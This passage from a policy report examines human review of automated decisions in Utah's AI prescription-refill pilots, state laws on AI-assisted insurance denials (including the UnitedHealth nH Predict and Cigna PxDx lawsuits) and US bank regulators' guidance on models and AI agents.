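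Legion's first threshold, more than 98% agreement over 250 cases, allows at most four disagreements. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would still have about a 13% chance of passing. The second threshold allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000 cases, and a system that just meets it could have a true disagreement rate of up to about 1.6%. The second test is much more demanding, but at that stage the pharmacy may already have dispensed the drug before the doctor sees the case.

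Nolla's requirement to miss no hard stops is stricter when more patients have one. If 10 of the first 100 patients do and the system catches all 10, its true miss rate could still be about 26%, because a system with that miss rate has roughly a 5% chance of catching all 10. If 50 of the first 500 do and the system catches them all, the miss rate could still be about 6%. Showing that the system misses fewer than 1% would take about 300 patients with hard stops, all caught, or 3,000 patients overall at the same frequency.

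A company can get more evidence by testing the software on cases built to contain hard stops. Fadul says Nolla ran more than 10,000 cases before the launch. These tests can show whether the software applies a rule correctly once it has the relevant fact, but they are weaker evidence of whether a real patient will mention that she is pregnant.

### Agreement with a doctor and being right

Doctronic's reviewers used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention a drug, the reviewer might approve the same unsafe refill for the same reason, and the case would count towards concordance. A doctor who started afresh with the patient and the full medical record would be better at catching missing information, but would cost much more.

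The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, made a similar objection in a June 2026 letter to Utah's medical board. It argued that concordance alone does not show that the tool is safe for independent use. It wants independent studies of whether the software misses clinically significant problems, contributes to medication errors or works worse for some groups of patients. It also warned of automation bias, which would raise concordance without making patients safer.

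A doctor's disagreement doesn't prove that the AI was wrong, either. Doctronic's application describes a company-run study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. Experts who reviewed the mismatches judged that the AI had done better in 36% of them. The study is weak evidence about refills because it tested diagnosis and the company ran it, but it shows why a doctor's answer is an imperfect standard.

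A concordance rate also gives every disagreement the same weight. Four disagreements over whether to wait for a routine test are less worrying than one missed drug interaction that could kill a patient. Doctronic rates its disagreements by risk. According to the office's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, none of the disagreements reported in roughly the first three months rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. These results are encouraging, but a doctor was approving every refill, so they don't show what would have happened without that review.

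### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a refill is a fresh medical decision, because the prescriber has to consider side effects, new interactions, the dose and whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

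The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the AI carries out the same kind of assessment the board described. Officials considered the pilot "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a doctor was approving every renewal. They invited the board to examine the concordance and escalation figures, but noted that the board's role is advisory.

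The state's reply is a good reason not to stop the first stage, provided that the doctors really review the cases. It answers the board's underlying concern less well, because the first stage is meant to determine whether doctors can stop checking renewals in advance. The American College of Physicians accepted that doctors were still reviewing every case, but it objected to the later stages and asked the board to oppose them until independent evidence shows that they are safe.

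The office makes a better argument for the state in its May memo, where it compares the AI with ordinary practice instead of an ideal doctor. Covering clinicians often work through a queue of refill requests with little review of each patient. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. Not taking prescribed medicines also harms patients, and the office cites an estimate of 125,000 resulting deaths a year in the United States.

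The comparison has limits, some of which the memo acknowledges. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Up-to-date records also matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's refills are for. The figure of 125,000 deaths covers every reason for not taking a medicine, including cost. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription. After three months, the office had no robust evidence that the pilot was reducing it.

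The dispute changed how the state works with the board. The two now have a joint working group on AI, and Nolla met with the board before receiving approval. A physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

### Liability and widening scope

Michelle Mello, a health-law professor at Stanford, has argued in *JAMA Health Forum* that the Doctronic contract is unclear about who is accountable if a prescribing error injures a patient. Normally the doctor who signs the prescription is responsible. The courts have not settled whether the company behind the AI shares that responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet", she said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

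Doctronic's terms of service supported her concern. In May the office found that the terms said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and no longer applying the other two clauses to AI renewals. It now says that its agreements forbid companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and require them to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or to self-insure. Doctronic says it has such a policy.

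This makes it more likely that an injured patient could collect damages, but it doesn't determine who was at fault. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also says that every prescription goes out under a responsible doctor's name and that the licensing standards for those doctors are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic agreement, in which the licensing division promises not to discipline a doctor for being the named prescriber. A patient could sue that doctor, but the division would not discipline the doctor for the same conduct.

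Mello also worries about scope creep, meaning that once an institution has accepted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. The companies hope to expand. Pavelle wants to add some injectable drugs, including GLP-1s for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. Fadul hopes that Nolla can eventually treat patients from the age of 13, and the company is exploring birth control. Utah's pilots went from refills to first prescriptions in about a year. On the day the state announced Nolla's pilot, it also announced one for August AI, another refill service, and one for Expect Fitness, which uses AI to plan pelvic-floor physiotherapy.

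So far the state has mostly tightened Doctronic's terms, by removing two drugs and requiring 250 prescriptions in each medication group. Zach Boyd, the office's director, said in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* that the August AI pilot adds outside evaluators, better links to medical records and a new formula for rating the risk of each type of prescription. Doctronic can use its AI only as its approved proposal allows, but the director can amend that proposal in writing after consulting the licensing division, so the AI could be given a wider role without a new law or the medical board's consent.

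## Health insurance: automated approvals and human denials

In Utah's pilots, the amount of human review depends on how well the AI has done so far. Under state health insurance laws, it depends on the decision, so an insurer's software may approve a request for care, but a clinician must make any decision to deny it on medical grounds.

The rule mostly concerns prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides whether to pay for a treatment before the patient has it. Insurers also review patients already in a facility to decide whether to keep paying. *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (UnitedHealth Group, 2026) calls this a continued stay review. In both kinds of review, the insurer usually asks whether the care is medically necessary.

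A one-way threshold makes sense because the two kinds of mistake harm different parties. If software wrongly approves a scan, the insurer pays for it and has good reason to find the error. If software wrongly refuses one, the patient pays or goes without, and the insurer saves money. Even with the threshold, the clinician's review isn't independent, because she sees only the requests the software did not approve and knows this before she opens the file.

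### Wordings in California, Texas, Iowa and Maryland

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* (2025) is stricter. A company that reviews care for an insurer may not use an automated decision system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". The definition includes software that only suggests or recommends a result. Companies may still use software for administrative support and fraud detection. The law took effect in September 2025 and covers plans issued or renewed from January 2026.

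Iowa's HF 2635 is more permissive. According to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), AI may do the first review of a request, but it may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading one on grounds of medical necessity. A qualified reviewer or clinical peer must make the denial.

Maryland relies more on reporting. According to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025), the state's HB 820 bars software from replacing a health professional's judgement. The state's insurance commissioner also receives a quarterly report on whether AI or other software played a part in adverse decisions.

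Suppose software recommends refusing a scan. A doctor reads the recommendation, then the patient's notes, and agrees. Iowa allows this because the recommendation was not the only basis for the refusal. California allows it if the doctor really made the decision. Maryland allows it but requires the insurer to report it. Texas may not allow it. On a strict reading of the Texas statute, the recommendation partly made the decision, so the insurer should have kept it from the doctor. On a looser reading, the doctor made the decision and the software only informed her. The statute doesn't settle which reading is correct, but a definition that covers mere recommendations favours the strict one.

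Texas is stricter in some respects, but its rule applies only to a finding that care is unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental. Software that leaves a request waiting in a queue therefore seems to fall outside it, whereas California and Iowa both cover delay.

The laws also differ on what insurers must explain. In Texas, a denial notice must state the main reasons, the clinical basis, the screening criteria and their source, and how to appeal to an independent reviewer. Iowa also requires written reasons and criteria. The reviewing organisation there must also attest to the reviewer's qualifications, but only to the doctor or hospital that made the request. Washington requires insurers to give the patient the reviewer's credentials as well.

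### The 2026 laws

RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts seven states that passed such laws in 2026. Three of the laws were in force by early December.

| State and bill | In force from | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Washington SB 5395 | 11 June 2026 | Only a licensed clinician may deny on medical grounds |
| Iowa HF 2635 | 1 July 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial, delay or downgrade |
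| Alabama SB 63 | 1 October 2026 | Insurers disclose their use of AI and consider the individual patient's circumstances |
| Colorado HB 1139 | 1 January 2027 | A qualified professional reviews a medical denial before it goes out |
| Georgia SB 444 | 1 January 2027 | A clinical peer takes part in the review before any denial |
| Utah SB 319 | 1 January 2027 | The reviewer exercises independent medical judgement |
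| Illinois SB 3114 | 1 January 2028 | A person reviews any decision to pay a claim at a lower rate than billed |

Illinois's law covers bills for care already given, not prior authorisation. RISE Health separately lists two more 2026 laws. Indiana's, in force since 1 July, resembles the Illinois law, and Maryland's HB 1563, in force since 1 June, requires quarterly reports of adverse decisions. Including the earlier laws in California, Texas, Arizona, Nebraska, Connecticut and Maryland, the total is fourteen states.

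These state laws generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage, the private plans that about half of eligible Americans use in place of traditional Medicare. Federal rules govern those plans and, since 2024, have required insurers to consider each patient's circumstances and have a clinician review denials. The best-known lawsuit over algorithmic denials concerns Medicare Advantage, so the patients in it can't simply invoke a state AI law.

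### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. His UnitedHealth plan paid for his care in a nursing facility from 1 to 20 July, then stopped on the ground that a longer stay was not medically necessary. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), his estate alleges that the family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. The estate and seven other plaintiffs blame nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth.

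According to the plaintiffs, nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of six million earlier patients, then estimates how long the patient will need care and sets a target discharge date. UnitedHealth Group agrees that the program estimates length of stay, and says it also estimates how much function the patient may regain, how much therapy and help at home they will need, how likely they are to return to hospital, and where similar patients went after discharge.

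The two sides disagree about what staff do with these estimates. The plaintiffs, relying on an investigation by the health news site STAT, allege that the company set targets to keep stays within 1% of the predicted days and disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. Under such an average, a coordinator who extended one patient's stay would have to shorten another's.

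UnitedHealth Group denies both allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, filed in September 2026. The court has not decided whether they are true.

The company says physicians make every denial. Care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve care but not refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to a medical director, a licensed physician who applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. About 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors work for naviHealth. If this account is accurate, the company already follows the one-way threshold.

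Even on that account, nH Predict could affect who loses coverage. UnitedHealth Group says that coordinators use it to help set the dates when they review whether a patient should stay, although their own clinical judgement is meant to take priority. A prediction of early discharge could therefore bring a case to a physician sooner, even if the physician never saw the prediction.

### Why the case turns on policy documents

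In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He kept the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith, which both rest on the company's own policy documents. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) quotes the promise that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care. The plaintiffs argue that the company promised this "without mention of any artificial intelligence", in the judge's words as quoted in the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

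UnitedHealth Group asked for permission to seek reconsideration, arguing in its *Letter from Defendants* (2025) that the promise follows the wording of a Medicare regulation, so federal law should override these claims too. Tunheim refused in June 2025 but confined the claims to breaches of the policy's terms.

As a result, the plaintiffs don't have to prove that the company refused care they needed. If software made the decisions, the company could have broken its promise even if every denial was medically correct. But physicians could have denied care that patients needed without breaking the promise. The contract claim also depends on wording the insurer chose, and it would have been much weaker if the policy had said "we use software and clinical staff to make decisions."

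The hardest question is what counts as a physician "making" a decision. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) contends that the company calls nH Predict's outputs recommendations but does not let employees depart from them. If so, the review was nominal, and a court could reasonably find that a physician who had to follow the prediction decided nothing. If the medical directors studied each file and were free to disagree, the contract claim would be weak even if they rarely disagreed.

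### The order of 9 March 2026

UnitedHealth wanted to limit discovery, the pretrial process in which each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins gave the plaintiffs much of what they had asked for.

The company must hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. It must also produce records going back to November 2017 of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care (care after a hospital stay). It has to identify the members of its internal AI Review Board and produce the board's documents on nH Predict. The order also covers the savings the company expected on post-acute care when it bought naviHealth,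 and government investigations into its use of AI in post-acute care.

UnitedHealth does not have to produce nH Predict's source code, data or rules, or the medical guidelines behind it, because the judge was not persuaded that these were relevant to the contract claims. She also denied requests for the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees and for documents about rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where the company says it doesn't use the program.

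This division suits a case about whether people or software made the decisions. An email telling coordinators to match the prediction would be strong evidence that the software was in control, and understanding it wouldn't require the source code. But without the code and data, the plaintiffs will find it hard to measure nH Predict's accuracy, which might remain unknown even if they win.

One of the plaintiffs' main statistics comes from a Senate investigation published in October 2024, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% in 2019, when it began using naviHealth and nH Predict, to 22.7% in 2022. The judge cited the increase as a reason to allow evidence from before 2019. The figures don't isolate the program's effect, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, and the pandemic disrupted hospitals and nursing homes in the same years.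 In *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff expects comparisons of incentives and policies before and after the 2019 change to help care providers who challenge denials.

The order did not decide whether nH Predict determines coverage, which Elkins called an argument about the merits, to be had later. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. Those dates may be pushed back, because the court's September *Scheduling Order* (2026) extended one deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and required the parties to propose new dates for the remaining deadlines.

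### Cigna and PxDx

The suit against the insurer Cigna concerns bills for treatment that patients have already had. In the *Third Amended Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs allege that Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system picks out treatments that do not match preset criteria, and that the company's doctors then reject the claims in batches without opening the patients' files. They allege that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

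Those figures come from a 2023 report by the news organisation ProPublica, which cited company documents. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*, Cigna called the report "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx works. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The Texas law defines an algorithm as any computerised set of steps for accomplishing a task, so this defence would probably fail in Texas if PxDx works as the plaintiffs describe. It might be stronger under a law that mentions only artificial intelligence.

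The court's only finding so far about the use of PxDx favours Cigna. The company's medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient, and that three of the six plaintiffs had no such letters. The plaintiffs offered no contrary evidence. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge therefore found no genuine dispute that PxDx had not processed those three plaintiffs' claims, so they could not sue over its use. A lawsuit can depend heavily on the record of which system handled a claim, especially when only the insurer holds that record.

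Other plaintiffs can still pursue claims that Cigna breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair-competition law. The unfair-competition claim relies on a part of California's health code that already required a competent licensed clinician to make medical denials before SB 1120 added its rule on AI. A judge who lets a claim proceed at this stage has not decided that it is true, as Courthouse News notes. On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members (Hoff 2026, Law360).

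### Why reversals on appeal are not an error rate

The Lokken plaintiffs say that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", based on their allegation that more than 90% of denials are reversed when patients appeal. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but the survey they cite covers plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, not Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth denies the error rate and says it does not know whether the 0.2% is right.

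Suppose both percentages were correct. Out of 10,000 denials, patients would appeal 20 and win 18. If the appeals were decided correctly, 18 of those denials were wrong and 2 were right. Nobody has checked the other 9,980, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 18 in 10,000 (0.18%), if all of those were right, to 9,998 in 10,000 (99.98%), if all were wrong.

In general, if patients appeal *a* out of *N* denials and win *r* of those appeals, the error rate lies between *r*/*N* and (*r* + *N* − *a*)/*N*. The gap between those limits is 1 − *a*/*N*, the share of denials that nobody appealed. A higher success rate on appeal raises both limits equally, so narrowing the gap requires more appeals or a separate check of the unappealed denials.

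Appealed cases probably differ from the others, so they are a poor basis for narrowing the range. Patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make 90% too high an estimate for all denials, but the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal. A reversal may also depend on records that the insurer did not have at first, and an appeal can wrongly uphold or overturn a denial.

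The complaint shows how unrepresentative appeals can be. Most of the appeals it describes for Lokken and the next four named plaintiffs failed. Glennette Kell won her first appeal on 27 September 2023, but she alleges that UnitedHealth had issued a second denial the day before. She lost her appeal against a later denial.

Better figures exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, the plans denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Under the same assumption about appeals, the error rate was between 9.6% and about 98%. The upper limit is too high to be useful, but the lower one means insurers refused more than 300,000 requests that they or an independent reviewer later approved. The figures do not show how many of those denials involved software.

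An investigator could measure the error rate by drawing a random sample of denied cases and asking independent clinicians to decide them without seeing the original decisions. A sample of 400 would give the rate to within about five percentage points, no matter how few patients had appealed.

### The case for automation

Insurers have a reasonable case for using software here. UnitedHealth Group points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly so that private plans could control costs, and that federal officials see reviews of care as a way to reduce inappropriate use. The company also says that estimating a discharge date early helps staff arrange home care or order safety equipment before the patient leaves.

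The volume of requests is another reason to automate approvals and leave denials to clinicians. Medicare Advantage plans made nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions in 2023 and approved about 94% of them. At ten minutes each, reviewing every request would take clinicians more than 8 million hours a year, while reviewing only the 3.2 million denials would take about 530,000 hours. Clinicians would have to review somewhat more than the denials, since they should approve some of the requests the software passes to them, but automatic approval would still save most of the time. Patients would also get quicker answers.

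This argument supports automating approvals much more than automating denials, because denials account for only about 6% of those hours. The newsletter also notes that traditional Medicare needed fewer than 400,000 such reviews in the same year, so insurers create much of the workload themselves by requiring prior authorisation more often.

Industry representatives have opposed further rules. According to the American Medical Association, they called any model law "premature" when a national body of state insurance legislators considered a draft in 2025. More than half of the fourteen states have acted since then.

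### What would show that a clinician really decided

The simplest evidence of whether a reviewer read a file is the time spent on it. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if that figure is accurate, Cigna's doctors were not reviewing patients individually. The denials could still have been correct, since some mismatches between a treatment and a diagnosis may be obvious. A longer time would not prove careful reading, because a file can sit open unread, so a log of which documents the reviewer opened would be better evidence.

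Where an insurer keeps no such log, staff numbers give a rough upper limit on the review time per case. If naviHealth's 122 medical directors each worked 1,800 hours a year and did nothing but review cases, they would have about 220,000 hours in total. That would allow at most 66 minutes per case for 200,000 cases a year, or less than seven minutes for 2 million. The company has not published the number of cases in its court filing, so outsiders can't calculate the actual limit.

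An override rate would show how often a clinician approves care after the software has pointed towards a denial. A rate near zero would be as ambiguous as the Spanish police's 95% agreement with VioGén. UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorisation in May 2023, which may have accidentally created a better test of the software's influence. If denials of nursing-facility care fell sharply then and nothing else changed, the program had probably influenced them, whereas the company's account would be more plausible if denials stayed the same.

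Penalties for disagreeing with the prediction can make a thorough review pointless. A nurse may read every page and still follow the prediction if her job depends on doing so. Evaluation forms, bonus rules and disciplinary files would show whether reviewers face such penalties, but it took a lawsuit to obtain the March order requiring UnitedHealth to produce many of these records.

None of the state laws, as the National Law Review, RISE Health and the American Medical Association summarise them, requires insurers to record minutes per case, override rates or penalties. Washington's comes closest. There, the human reviewer must consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances, which gives an inspector something specific to check. Insurers in Washington must also report the percentage of their denials that AI aided. That figure measures how much they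 use AI, but it doesn't show whether their clinicians read the files.

Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect a review company's use of automated systems at any time. But the bill doesn't list any records that the company must keep for these inspections, so an inspector may find that nobody measured how long doctors spent on each denial.

Maryland's newest law avoids the problem by letting the commissioner investigate a significant increase in adverse decisions, whatever caused it, based on quarterly reports of their number. Those reports would show a jump like UnitedHealth's, from 8.7% to 22.7%, within months if it happened in a plan that the state regulates. By contrast, the Senate published its figures on UnitedHealth two years after the last denials they cover.

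## Banks and trading firms: checking the system instead of each decision

State insurance laws require a clinician to review a case before the software's output can lead to a denial. Banks and trading firms usually let the software's decision take effect at once, and have people test, limit and monitor the system that makes it.

Volume and speed are the obvious reasons to check the system instead of each decision. Suppose a bank has a model that scores five million card payments a day for fraud and blocks those with high scores. If staff spent one minute on each payment, the bank would need more than 10,000 people working eight-hour days, and customers would have to wait at the till. Checking only the blocked payments, say 10,000 a day, would take about 21 people, but most of those customers would have paid another way before anyone reviewed the block.

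Banks can also measure how well such a model works, because customers soon report payments they did not make. An insurer that relies on appeals gets no comparable count of its mistakes. Each payment is also small, and the bank can refund a loss.

### A fraud model under the 2026 guidance

Model risk management is the set of procedures a bank uses to test, approve, document and monitor its quantitative models. On 17 April 2026, three US regulators issued new guidance on it: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The guidance is known as SR 26-2, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that carries it, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

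The bank first has to establish whether it has a "model", which the agencies define as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The fraud score meets this definition, but a fixed rule that blocks every payment over $2,000 from a new phone does not, even though it might stop as many customers.

The bank then rates the model's materiality, which combines its exposure (how much the bank's business depends on the output) with its purpose. A model that blocks payments across the whole card business is clearly material. The bank might only list an immaterial model and watch for signs that it is becoming important. Materiality is separate from inherent risk, which rises with complexity, poor data and the number of assumptions.

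Developers start with a written statement of the model's purpose and test the model against it. Out-of-sample testing uses payments that the developers kept out of the training data. Out-of-time testing uses payments from a different period. This test is usually harder for a fraud model because criminals change their methods.

Validation generally comes before first use. A bank that needs the model urgently can launch it first, but should tell those affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. One part of validation, outcomes analysis, compares the model's results with what happened. If 4,000 of the day's 10,000 blocked payments were fraudulent and the model let through another 1,000 frauds, it caught 80% of the fraud, but 60% of the payments it blocked were legitimate. The agencies set no pass mark for either figure, so the bank chooses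 its own.

Validators also assess whether the design is sound. With a traditional model, they can ask whether the underlying theory makes sense, but a machine-learning model may have no theory that anyone can state. The agencies accept that it may then be more practical to use interpretability measures, such as SHAP and LIME, or to compare the model's results with those of other models. Neither method fully replaces evaluating a theory. For example, two models trained on the same flawed data can agree and both be wrong. A bank can still validate a model that nobody can fully explain, provided that the other evidence is good.

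The agencies expect "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts, throughout the model's life. These experts need relevant knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. In its draft, the ICO asks for similar qualities in a person who reviews a single decision. If an expert can write a critical memo but cannot delay the launch, the review of the whole system is only nominal.

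After launch, the bank monitors whether the model still performs as expected. If a new travel card leads many honest customers to pay from abroad, false alarms may rise, and the bank may have to adjust the scores, recalibrate the model or rebuild it. The bank also keeps an inventory of its models and documents recommendations, responses and exceptions. The inventory helps it spot weaknesses that several models share, such as a faulty data feed. If the bank bought the model, the supplier may withhold the code and data, but the bank should still validate the product and monitor its results.

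None of these steps requires a person to look at an individual payment, or the bank to keep an audit log of each decision.

### What the regulators relaxed

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011, after the financial crisis showed that some banks' models had badly underestimated losses. The new guidance is shorter and looser. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the old guidance was aimed at banks with $1 billion or more in assets. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion, although it may also apply to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

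The agencies also say that departing from the guidance will not in itself bring supervisory criticism. They can still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that nobody validated the fraud model can't rely on SR 26-2 alone. She would have the harder task of showing that the omission was unsafe or broke a law.

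Two of the cuts that Orrick lists are especially relevant to human review. The agencies removed the 2011 guidance's detailed discussion of separating validators from developers, including their reporting lines and pay. They now say that quality depends on the rigour of the review, not on organisational structure. They also removed the detailed discussion of override analysis, in which a bank examines the cases where staff overruled a model. This was one of the few parts of the guidance that covered human judgement about individual cases.

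The regulators loosened the rules after complaints, reported by Orrick, that examiners applied the old guidance more rigidly than its drafters intended, especially at small banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

### AI agents fall outside the guidance

Suppose the bank adds an AI agent that messages each customer whose payment was blocked, asks a few questions, and releases the payment if the answers are satisfactory. SR 26-2 still covers the fraud model but not the agent, because the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Yet the agent now makes the final decision on the 10,000 payments a day that are most likely to be fraudulent.

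Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the exclusion in a speech, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026). She said supervisors had applied the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new technology may need a different approach. She expects banks to govern these systems through their other risk-management practices.

Existing law still applies to the AI agent, including consumer protection and anti-money-laundering rules. A bank that uses AI in lending must still tell borrowers why it refused them. Guidance on suppliers covers AI that a bank buys, but the regulators have proposed a looser replacement. Comments on the proposal closed on 16 November, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026).

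In June, sources told Reuters that supervisors wanted to know whether banks had "kill switches" for AI (CNA, *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*). By October, supervisors were asking how banks limit AI agents, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and whether banks can audit an agent's decisions (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026).

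In April the OCC said the agencies would "in the near future" publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. The request was still planned on 9 July, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and there was no sign of it by early December. The FDIC has published its own request, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes it as a review of IT examinations.

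### The OCC's framework of November 2026

The OCC (2026) acted first and alone, giving its examiners a framework on 4 November for assessing banks' use of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI. The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems and creates no new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that most of the framework concerns what a bank "may" or "could" do. The framework is written for examiners of national banks and federal savings associations, so state-chartered banks supervised by the Federal Reserve or the FDIC have no direct equivalent.

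The OCC rates risk by consequences and autonomy instead of technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The April guidance, by contrast, excludes simple rules regardless of what they do. The OCC's framework has four illustrative tiers. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC puts real-time credit decisions in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the second.

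The bank's new agent would probably attract the OCC's attention, since Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists systems that release fraud holds among the higher-consequence uses. The OCC suggests that a bank define what an agent may do in terms it can test. For example, the bank could test "release payments under $500 after an identity check, and escalate the rest", but not "help customers with blocked payments". If the agent released a $900 payment, the bank could treat that as a control failure even if the payment was genuine.

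The OCC treats human approval as one possible control but doesn't assume that it works. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports that the agency warns against nominal review. Five people approving all 10,000 releases in an eight-hour day would have about 14 seconds for each. For agents that act at this volume, the framework also describes narrow permissions, rate limits, circuit breakers that suspend activity, and kill switches.

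Ordinary validation is harder for the agent than for the fraud model because the agent may respond differently to similar messages and the supplier may change the underlying model. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank can borrow principles from model risk management but adapt how often it tests and how independent the testers are.

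Records matter more under the OCC's framework than under SR 26-2. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) advises that records of approvals and interventions can help show whether oversight was effective, and activity records may be needed to show whether an agent stayed within its authority. But departing from the framework is not by itself grounds for a "matter requiring attention", the formal finding examiners use to make a bank fix a problem.

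### Banks and critics on the gap

The American Bankers Association welcomed the April guidance, saying it makes room for responsible innovation. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) accepts that the old framework suited large language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. Under SR 11-7, each model had a named owner and an independent validator. But when several agents work together, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and it may be unclear who is responsible for the result.

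At Bank of England roundtables, British firms said traditional validation "wouldn't be sustainable" as AI agents spread and asked for more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails, according to Shaping Tomorrow's digest *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026).

There is little evidence on how well banks are prepared. In a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 banking professionals, cited by the software vendor CIMCON, 72% named either kill-switch protocols or the reporting of AI failures as their least-prepared area. CIMCON concludes that nearly three in four banks doubt they could shut down a malfunctioning system. The survey doesn't support that, because the 72% combines two different weaknesses and respondents were asked which area was weakest, not whether their bank could cope.

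Excluding agents is reasonable because validating a model once before launch reveals little about a system that keeps changing. The exclusion is harder to justify in terms of risk, because the bank in the example has detailed guidance for the model that blocks a payment but only optional suggestions, from one regulator, for the agent that releases it.

### Limits on orders in automated trading

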